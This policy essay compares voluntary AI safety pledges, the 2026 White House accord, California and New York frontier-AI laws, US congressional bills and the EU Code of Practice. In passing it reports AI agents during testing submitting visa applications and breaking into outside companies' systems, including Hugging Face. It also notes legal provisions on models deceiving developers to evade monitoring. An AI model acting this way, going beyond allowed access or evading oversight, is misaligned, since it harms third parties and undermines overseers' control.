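A task force that the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force oversees the accord. It has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It first acted in response to an incident in which an Anthropic model submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman cited by Gold (2026) in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The task force soon told AI developers to report incidents and warned them, "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

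A rule for reporting incidents would fill a gap, since the four steps send information only to the company's own managers and directors. But an agency without legal powers depends on the company to admit incidents that nobody else has noticed, which are the ones a reporting rule is meant to reveal.

On 3 December the task force met representatives of all six companies and set the accord's first deadlines. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the deadlines from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will introduce its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

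The dates make the accord more precise. Before December, a company that had done nothing could say it was still working on its audit, but from January anyone can ask whether it has an auditor and who that is. Several companies published their first frameworks because of the clear deadline set in Seoul, so the new dates may well lead to six auditors and six internal teams.

The companies have not yet promised any audit findings. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, notes that the pledges are still voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline to finish. The standards due in January are internal to each company, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. News reports after the meeting still called the accord nonbinding. One report, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), said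 the meeting "adds heft to the agreement", which is fair if "heft" means pressure to show some action by a set date.

### The five arrangements side by side

None of the arrangements has a formal penalty or creates a duty that a court would clearly enforce, so the table shows only the other three tests.

| Arrangement | Precision | Coverage | Outside checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Low | 16 companies; only models that beat earlier ones | None |
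| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Clear deadline, but companies set their own thresholds | 20 companies in several countries; development as well as deployment | None required |
| Testing agreements, 2024 | Fairly clear about access | Two companies at first, wider since May 2026 | Government scientists |
| June 2026 order | 30-day window; detailed framework secret | The most cyber-capable models of companies that volunteer | National security agencies |
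| September 2026 accord | Vague about controls; dates since December | Six companies; training as well as deployment | An auditor that the company hires |

The arrangements became firmer in some ways over time and weaker in others. The accord's deadlines and its coverage of training improve on 2023, but it has fewer than half as many signatories. The Seoul promise not to build a model with intolerable risks was stricter than anything in the accord.

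Better checking has a limited effect because a developer caught skipping a test pays no fine. The only deterrents are bad publicity, lost customers, lawsuits under general law and the fear of later legislation. Trump pointed to such deterrents when he said that the companies themselves were at stake if something went wrong. But the risk to their reputations did not prevent the companies' agents from breaking into other firms' systems. A company also cannot lose more than it is worth, while a dangerous model could do far more damage than that.

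### The case for negotiating

The main argument for these agreements is speed. The six companies and the president signed the accord in one day, while the European law on car emissions took five years from its announcement to its first binding target. The process was slower than that comparison suggests, because it took another nine weeks to set any deadlines and the first audits have no end date. Still, a developer that hires an auditor this December will have one sooner than any federal bill introduced in September could have required.

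Agreements can also combine knowledge that the two sides hold separately. The companies know how their models work. The government has classified intelligence and expertise in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that no private company can replicate, as OpenAI argued in *A blueprint for a federal framework*. The paper presents voluntary commitments and cooperation with CAISI as foundations for later rules, and OpenAI would benefit if those rules started from its existing practices. Still, a company shouldn't have to work out for itself what would help someone make a nerve agent, and an official needs access to the model to find out whether it would provide that help.

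A law could force a company to provide that access, but companies may share more when they volunteer, because they don't expect what they share to be used as evidence against them. They may include early versions of a model and frank explanations of what worries their own staff. The discovery of ChatGPT Agent's flaws is a small example of the benefit. But the company decides what to share, and it can stop if the findings cost it too much.

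Agreements also let governments try out methods before making them compulsory. Wang and colleagues recognise that voluntary measures allow companies to test different approaches and to use the same one in several countries. Duball reports that Zuckerberg described the accord as a start and not "the only thing we will ever do". French governments used some of their environmental agreements as trials for later regulations. Officials would have to learn what the auditors found and which methods worked for the accord to serve as a trial, but the accord contains no promise to tell them.

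### The case against the terms

Critics mostly object to the accord's vagueness and its reliance on the companies' own judgement. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, argued that only regulation, strong legal liability and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California (USC), doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing", and pointed to the recent hacking incidents. Shri Narayanan, also at USC, was more sympathetic and saw the accord as an attempt to balance regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety.

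The 2023 commitments give the critics some evidence. Researchers who tried to score them had to invent criteria for what counted as protecting children or advancing privacy, because the text had none. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also wanted companies to publish a report, for instance after six months, on what they had changed because of their promises. The accord includes neither idea, although the December dates partly meet the first.

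The most detailed criticism concerns the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that the accord does not define who is qualified to carry out an assessment, what makes an assessor independent, or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then certify them. It could also agree to leave the most serious risks out of its assessment, and customers might mistake its favourable report for approval of the whole model. Desai wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications, disclose their business ties to the developer, and state clearly what their reports leave out.

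Desai runs Schellman, which sells this kind of assessment, so stricter requirements for auditors would probably bring it customers and keep out cheaper competitors. Her remedy therefore warrants caution, especially accreditation, which established firms already have. Her commercial interest gives little reason to doubt her description of the gap, because the published text of the third step calls for an "independent" auditor without defining the word.

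An audit can still have value when the company chooses its auditor. Companies listed on American stock exchanges also choose and pay the firms that check their accounts. But after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed a law in 2002 that barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and created a board to inspect their work and punish bad audits. An AI developer can meet the accord's third step with an auditor that is free to sell it consulting and that no such board oversees.

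## What has open lobbying over AI laws produced?

Open lobbying has produced enforceable AI safety law only in the states, and the state laws don't require much. In August 2024, California's legislature passed a bill that would have required yearly independent audits, two years before six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors. The governor vetoed it. In 2025 he signed a narrower bill that didn't require audits, and New York's governor signed a similar one three months later. Members of Congress proposed many AI safety bills in 2026 but had passed none by early December.

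### California's first attempt

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote the 2024 bill, SB 1047. It covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations and cost more than $100 million. The final text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm, and they would have needed a way to shut their models down promptly.

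"Reasonable care" is a vague standard, but courts would have interpreted it, as they have interpreted the Sherman Act. The bill would have required them to consider, among other things, whether a developer's safety protocol was worse than those of companies with comparable models.

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as did the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and several Democratic members of Congress from California. Its supporters included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk and the screen actors' union. Anthropic asked for changes, got several, and then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

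Some objections concerned real burdens. The bill covered modified copies of a model unless whoever modified them had spent more than about $10 million on computing, so a company that let anyone download its model could have been responsible for changes it knew nothing about. Other objections were less accurate. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) concluded that potential misrepresentations of the text had influenced the final amendments. Critics had warned, for instance, that developers could go to prison for honest mistakes. The criminal penalty applied only to lying to the state, but Wiener still removed it.

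The bill also lost votes in the state senate, which had first passed it 32 to 1 (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1047*, 2024). The final votes were 30 to 9 in the senate and 48 to 16 in the assembly (encyclopedia entry, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*). Overriding a veto would have taken 54 votes in the assembly.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He argued that a law aimed at the largest models would miss smaller ones used in risky settings and give the public a false sense of security. That argument supports a broader bill at least as well as a narrower one. The law he signed a year later used the same threshold as SB 1047, 10^26 operations.

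### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. They reported in June 2025, and Wiener's new bill, SB 53, followed their recommendation to focus on transparency. The full text is in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) from AGORA, a public archive of AI laws.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
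| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut its models down promptly | No requirement |
| Audits | Independent auditor every year | Framework must describe how the developer uses outside assessors |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
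| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the threshold | A state agency, with a new board's approval | The legislature, on a department's advice |

Under SB 1047, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million for a model that cost $1 billion in computing to train. The fine would have applied only to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, so a developer that merely skipped an audit would probably have faced a court order instead.

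Lobbying doesn't explain every difference between the two bills, because Newsom's experts also favoured a lighter approach. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) gives better evidence of what lobbying removed. It lists changes that legislators made to the second bill "to address opposition concerns". An earlier version, which the committee had approved by 10 votes to 0, required independent audits from 2030 and set a maximum fine of $10 million. It also let the attorney general adjust which developers the law covered, and it extended whistleblower protections beyond employees to contractors. Legislators removed all of these provisions. The earlier version would also have made developers publish their assessments of models they use only in-house, but the amended bill replaced this with confidential summaries for a state office.

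The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, two technology industry groups, still opposed the bill. Three more business associations opposed it unless legislators amended it further, although the committee noted that some groups may not have had time to react to the latest changes. Unions, civil society groups, AI safety organisations and Anthropic supported the bill, but the unions had no seat in a negotiation and no power to refuse a weaker text.

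In one concession to opponents, legislators raised the annual revenue at which the main duties begin from $100 million to $500 million. Smaller developers that train very large models therefore have to publish only a basic report on each model.

The narrower definition of an incident may matter more than the longer deadline. SB 1047 would have required developers to report a model that acted on its own initiative in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that have already caused death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an AI agent escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers, causing $5 million of damage but injuring nobody, SB 1047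 would probably have required a report within three days, while SB 53 might not require one.

### How firmly SB 53 binds

SB 53 creates a legal duty backed by a fine, unlike any of the companies' agreements with governments. According to the California Legislature's analysis, a large developer can be fined for failing to follow its own framework. Under the Seoul commitments, a company that ignored its framework risked only criticism.

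The law sets clear deadlines and thresholds. It also requires a framework to cover ten listed subjects, including the security of model weights and the risk that a model evades oversight, but the developer decides what to write about each one. The assembly committee described the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, without setting any standard for doing it well.

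The law has better coverage than the September accord because a large developer can't avoid it by declining to sign. It also applies to models before release, since developers must send summaries to the state, normally every three months, of any catastrophic risk from using those models internally.

SB 53 is weaker on outside checking. No inspector tests the models, and a developer that never uses an outside assessor can apparently comply by saying so. The state relies on company reports, a ban on materially misleading statements, and employees. Employees responsible for assessing or managing critical risks can report a danger or a violation to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. It does not give any employee the power to halt work, which the Swedish safety stewards had.

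The $1 million fine is small for companies of this size, equal to 0.2% of a year's sales at the revenue threshold. If following a framework delayed a release by a month and cost the developer $200 million, the fine alone would not deter it from breaking the framework unless a court counted hundreds of violations. Fear of a public finding that it had broken the law would probably deter it more.

### New York's version

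New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California enacted SB 53. As passed, the act was closer to SB 1047. It prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes that the legislature agreed to pass later. The changes removed the ban on release, lowered the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million, and brought much of the text in line with California's. New York kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and created an office in its financial regulator to oversee developers. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

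In both California and New York, a large majority of legislators voted to ban the release of unreasonably dangerous models, but neither ban got past the governor. An industry that has lost the vote has good reason to lobby the governor, because it needs to persuade only one person. Governors also have their own reasons to worry about companies leaving the state. But the laws that the two states did pass also show an advantage of leaving several legislatures free to act, since New York could start from California's text and tighten a deadline without reopening the whole argument.

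### Did promises prepare the law or weaken it?

Peter Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy analyst, argued during the February 2025 Paris summit that promises are often a step towards law. His *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* describes a sequence in which companies write internal policies, governments turn these into joint commitments, and the practices that work become industry standards. If too few companies follow the standards, legislators can make them compulsory. He gave the example of aviation, where voluntary practices later became the basis for federal rules.

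SB 53 fits this account well. The California legislature found that the major developers had already made published safety frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them reported enough, so reporting had to be mandatory and standardised. The statute came 16 months after the Seoul commitments, while the comparable process in aviation took decades.

If the forestalling argument is right, the promises should have made a law less likely, but they did not prevent this one. SB 1047 also passed three months after companies signed the Seoul commitments, so the promises evidently did not satisfy legislators.

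The companies' promises may have made the eventual law milder. SB 53's central duty is to publish a safety framework, which the leading companies already did, so they could accept it with little change. Audits and the shutdown requirement would have demanded more of them, and neither became law. SB 53 did go beyond the promises by requiring incident reports to the state and protecting whistleblowers. If no company had published a framework, California might have passed something like SB 1047, or it might have passed nothing because legislators lacked a model they knew companies could follow.

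Turning a promise into law also did not stop companies from weakening it. Under SB 53, a developer can drop a safeguard by changing its framework first and then complying with the new version, though it must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training, and it did not require the company to keep that promise.

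Wildeford himself doubted that the usual sequence would be fast enough for AI. He pointed out that competition rewards companies that abandon their promises, and that legislators usually learn from disasters. A dam collapse in 1911 killed 78 people and led to Pennsylvania's first dam safety law, but a large enough AI disaster might leave no chance to write a better law afterwards.

### Promises in court

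A promise can also gain legal weight without a statute. Wildeford summarises an argument by Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung that negligence law already applies to careless AI developers. Courts deciding whether a company took reasonable care often look at what similar companies do, so a precaution that began as a promise can become the standard even for companies that never promised it.

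Older laws can also cover new uses of AI. After a political consultant used a cloned voice of President Biden to discourage people from voting in a primary, the Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million under rules based on a 1991 robocall law.

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over a more serious incident in July, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Los Angeles Times reported that the state called the attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

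OpenAI could reply that Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests, so its own precautions were normal for the industry. That defence can fail, because a whole industry can be careless. In 1932, an American court held the owners of two tugboats liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather reports, even though most tugs had none.

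The lawsuit can't undo the break-in, and a judgment could take years. But the state can demand internal documents that neither SB 53 nor the accord would have made public. If the two sides settle, a judge could also make the negotiated terms enforceable, unlike OpenAI's agreements with the White House.

### Congress and the state laws

Congress has spent much of its time on AI debating whether states should be allowed to regulate it at all. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove it. Public Citizen, which had opposed the moratorium, called the vote a major victory for the public over the AI industry. The margin overstates senators' opposition to preemption, since Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

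President Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. His December 2025 executive order threatened to withhold federal funds from states whose AI laws the administration objected to. Senators Murphy and Schatz introduced a bill to repeal the order, just after the White House renewed its call for preemption, according to a release from Murphy's office, *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so SB 53 stayed in force.

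Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the most detailed attempt at a compromise in June 2026. Their 269-page draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI. Large developers would have to publish frameworks much like those California requires, with the same $500 million revenue threshold and definition of catastrophic risk.

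The draft would be firmer than SB 53 in at least one respect, since violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Trahan's office also promised auditing standards, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. But *The Great American AI Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) defines acceptable risk mitigation partly in terms of a model's anticipated benefits, so developers could argue that a very useful model justifies more risk.

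Safety groups objected mainly to preemption. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that the draft would turn today's minimum standard into "a federal ceiling". His group ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. The bargaining model gives his objection some support. State legislatures are the only ones in the country that have passed frontier safety laws, so overriding them for three years would remove the most credible legislative threat to the industry. Supporters can reply that the override would expire, and that a national rule with daily fines would bind companies more firmly than three similar state laws, including the one in Illinois.

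Congress could avoid this trade-off by setting a federal minimum and letting states exceed it. SB 53 already takes a similar approach, allowing California to let developers follow a federal incident-reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict.

### Many bills and one objection

After the July incidents, members of both parties introduced proposals faster than committees could consider them.

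| Proposal in 2026 | What it would do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (Obernolte and Trahan) | Public frameworks, daily fines, three-year preemption | Draft released in June |
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | Government tests before deployment | Announced in July |
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and Moran) | Let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action against dangerous systems | Introduced in July |
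| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | A "kill switch" for AI | Blocked in the Senate in September |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar's talks | Duty of care, power to block a release, preemption | Stalled in September |
| AI Risk Management and Security Act (Warner) | Safety board with enforceable standards | Blocked in the Senate on 29 September |

Senator Warner's office (2026), Representative Ted Lieu's office (*House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026) and The Express Tribune (*US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026) describe the three smaller bills. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were also pressing for a vote on their own bill (Solender, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

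The talks had the best chance of producing a law, because the three senators included John Thune, the majority leader, and Cruz, who chairs the responsible committee. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' account of the terms. Developers would have a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and the government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws. The negotiators disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

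These terms would have restored much of what SB 1047 had lost, but no text was public. Among the companies, OpenAI supported the talks most strongly. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups were sceptical and feared that the result would let the industry police itself. On 10 September the senators seemed about to introduce a bill, but by 29 September the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

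That same day, while AI executives were at the White House to sign their voluntary accord, Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass his second bill by unanimous consent. The bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. It would have required developers to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours for those posing an imminent threat to national security. Warner told senators that he had pared the bill down as far as possible, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

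Cruz objected, and a single objection is enough to block passage by unanimous consent (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). He argued that the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much power. He wanted a role for "independent judges" and a solution to the "patchwork" of state laws, and he said Congress should not legislate hastily.

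The Senate held no vote on Warner's bill, so it did not vote against regulation. The bill did not yet have a number, and even a senator who wants a law could reasonably object to such a quick procedure. But the slower procedure wasn't producing a law either. An ordinary bill usually needs the support of 60 of the 100 senators, then House approval and the president's signature, and neither Speaker Mike Johnson nor Trump wanted a law. Senators left Washington until after the November elections.

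Pluralist theory predicts strict laws soon after disasters. The July break-ins caused public alarm and a burst of bills, but there were few identifiable victims to lobby for those bills. Brian Schatz, who co-sponsored Warner's bill, told reporters that the Senate should return early if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, which suggests that an incident might have to be much worse before Congress acts quickly.

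### Money in the elections

The industry also tried to influence who would write the laws. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state elections.

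Public First, a rival network that Carson leads with a former Republican congressman, aimed to raise about $50 million for candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. On these early figures, the groups that wanted lighter regulation had nearly four times as much money. Much of Public First's money also came from an AI company, so the contest was partly between developers. Pluralists expected strong groups to provoke opposition, but mostly from the people those groups might harm.

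The spending may have influenced legislators even where no advertisement ran. A state legislator who saw what happened to Bores could decide not to sponsor a strict AI bill, and nobody would find out. In the bargaining model, this lowers the chance of a law and weakens any agreement with the companies.

### Companies that ask for laws

By the end of 2026, the heads of several leading developers were publicly asking for regulation. On 12 September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown and government oversight in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the general direction.

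Amodei published a second part on 30 November. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) lists Amodei's proposals for Congress: mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators working inside the companies, and government power to block training or releases. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. The same day, Altman and Brockman argued for shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Hassabis endorsed a British proposal for an international agreement that humans must always control AI.

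David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that audits and assessments are fixed costs that a giant company can absorb and a start-up can't, especially if the start-up sells many small custom models.

How far he is right depends on which developers a law covers. If compliance costs $10 million a year, that is 2% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales and 0.05% for one with $20 billion, so the burden is uneven. But under a law with SB 53's threshold, a developer with $50 million in revenue would avoid nearly all of it. The drawback of such an exemption is that a small company can also release a dangerous model, and users can strip the safeguards from a model they have downloaded.

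Amodei's proposed wait also fits the capture theory badly. It would most hurt the companies whose new models are best at AI research, including Anthropic, although a wait that applied to everyone might also help the leaders stay ahead. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic had recently delayed training its next model by six weeks, though no law required it. The delay doesn't rule out self-interest, but it makes the company's stated fears harder to dismiss as a lobbying tactic.

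The free-rider problem is a simpler explanation for why a company might want a law. Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree among themselves to slow down, and Amodei wrote that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

A company also risks little by publicly asking for regulation when no law is likely. Its position on a particular bill is better evidence of what it wants, and the companies' positions differ. Anthropic supported SB 53 and paid for campaigns against candidates who oppose such laws. OpenAI favoured Senate talks on overriding the state laws, and its president helped fund Leading the Future. As of 2 December, VandeHei and Allen counted no new laws since Amodei's first essay.

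## What happens when companies help write the detail of an AI law?

The European Union passed its AI law before it asked companies to help write the detail, so the law would still apply to a developer that walked out of the talks. In this approach, called co-regulation, a statute sets the duty and the penalty, while companies and others help write the rules for meeting the duty. California's SB 53 also leaves much of the detail to developers, but each developer writes its own framework. In Europe, developers, researchers and campaigners argued over a single text, and officials then judged whether it was good enough.

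### The duty came first

The AI Act of 2024 places two levels of duty on providers of general-purpose models, which can do many tasks. Every provider must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. Providers of the most advanced models have further duties because those models may pose "systemic risk", meaning harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

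A provider of such a model must notify the Commission, test the model, and assess and reduce its risks. *Article 55* (activeMind.legal) also requires the provider to report serious incidents "without undue delay" and ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity. These duties are binding but vague. For example, adequate security could mean anything from a locked server room to defences against a foreign intelligence service.

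The Act therefore provided for a code of practice to fill in the detail, due by 2 May 2025. If the code was not finished by 2 August, or if the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises these models) found it inadequate, *Article 56* allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself. The Commission would have needed the support of member states' representatives, but not a new law.

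Unlike the company in the bargaining model, a developer could not escape the duty by stalling, because the law already existed. Companies could still try to make the detailed rules cheap to follow, and some may have preferred a vague duty to a precise code.

### Thirteen experts and a thousand participants

The Commission appointed 13 independent experts, not the companies, to lead the drafting, which drew comments from over 1,000 interested parties, according to Portugal Global's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. Three of the four working groups dealt with safety and security. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists their chairs as the AI researchers Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake.

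The experts published drafts of the Code in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025). Between drafts they took comments through a survey and working-group meetings. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* mentions that they also held separate workshops for model providers. The final text was two months late and came three weeks before the duties it explained took effect.

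Three of the safety duties changed considerably between the first draft and the last.

| | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation | Sufficient independent testing before deployment | Independent evaluation, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or the company searched for qualified evaluators and found none |
| Risks every provider must assess | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation; automated AI research; large-scale discrimination | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; manipulation |
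| Incident reports | Without undue delay | Within 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

The incident rule became much more precise, but Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticizes the Code for leaving the criteria for a serious incident open, so a company can still argue about whether the reporting period has started. The rule on outside evaluation also became clearer, but it gained exceptions. A developer that releases a slightly better model every few months may be able to use the first exception repeatedly, if it can justify the claim that each new model is about as safe as the last.

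The list of risks that every provider must assess became shorter, and no longer includes automated AI research as a separate risk. Providers must still consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, and must treat a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of danger. Dropping automated research from the list looks more serious now that Amodei has proposed a waiting period before new models do such work.

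The drafts don't show who caused each change. The first draft was an outline, so later versions would have become more detailed even without lobbying. There was also a reasonable case for dropping discrimination, because the Act deals with it separately in its rules for high-risk uses such as hiring.

### The complaint about access

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, argued in April 2025 that large technology companies had weakened the Code. They said Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI had privileged access to the drafting, according to CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code*. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential paper in which Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". The American government also pushed for a weaker Code in a letter to the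 Commission, according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025).

Others made similar complaints. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission had given a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the drafting. The European Writers' Council, which took part in the process, called the procedures flawed in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the two campaign groups had also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman, alleging that consultancies the Commission hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest.

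The Commission says that independent experts wrote the Code in a process open to many kinds of participants. In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the chairs and vice-chairs also describe themselves as independent experts with experience in industry, academia and policymaking. The Act gives providers a special role by letting the AI Office invite them to take part in drawing up a code, while civil society groups and academics "may support the process".

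Equal access to the drafts would not have given everyone equal influence. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the inclusive process but found its speed and technical difficulty a barrier. Unlike a writers' association, a developer can assign lawyers and engineers to work on a draft full time.

As with the meetings over the Volcker Rule, the companies' access is easier to prove than their influence. The final text offers mixed evidence of influence. The list of risks shrank, but a duty of outside evaluation survived, while California's audit requirement did not. Meta also refused to sign, so the industry can't have got everything it wanted.

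### What a signature does

The Code creates no legally binding obligations of its own, according to Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI*. Companies can sign it to show that they are obeying the Act. The Commission and the member states' AI Board have accepted the Code as adequate for this purpose, but following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, according to Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

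Companies that sign the Code get more predictable supervision. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promised to focus on whether they follow the Code, and the Act lets it take their commitments into account when it sets a fine. A company that doesn't sign must show in another adequate way that it meets the same duties.

This reverses the usual free-rider problem. Developers could avoid all the obligations in the White House accord by staying out of it. But a developer that stays out of the Code is still bound by the obligations, and it loses a convenient way of proving that it meets them. The Dutch covenants had a similar advantage, because factories needed environmental permits whether they signed or not.

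Most of the leading Western developers signed the code. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) counted 26 early signatories, but the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* later listed 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the rules on transparency and copyright. No major Chinese developer is on the list.

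Bargaining over the Code continues after companies sign it. The signatories have set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply it consistently. Campaigners and academics have places on a separate forum, which can only advise. In November 2026 the forum elected one co-chair from a digital rights group and one from a Portuguese AI company, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

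### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. During that year the AI Office relied on "technical compliance dialogues", which the Commission still describes as its first tool of choice. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes supervision in that period as very cooperative. Mätzler's firm represents model providers in the EU, so it saw the process from their side.

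The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. It asked developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright. The law requires companies to answer, and the Commission can fine a company solely for continuing to ignore it.

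The break-ins by AI agents that summer were the first serious test. KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI providers to "get their house in order" and warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The task force overseeing the White House accord has no such power.

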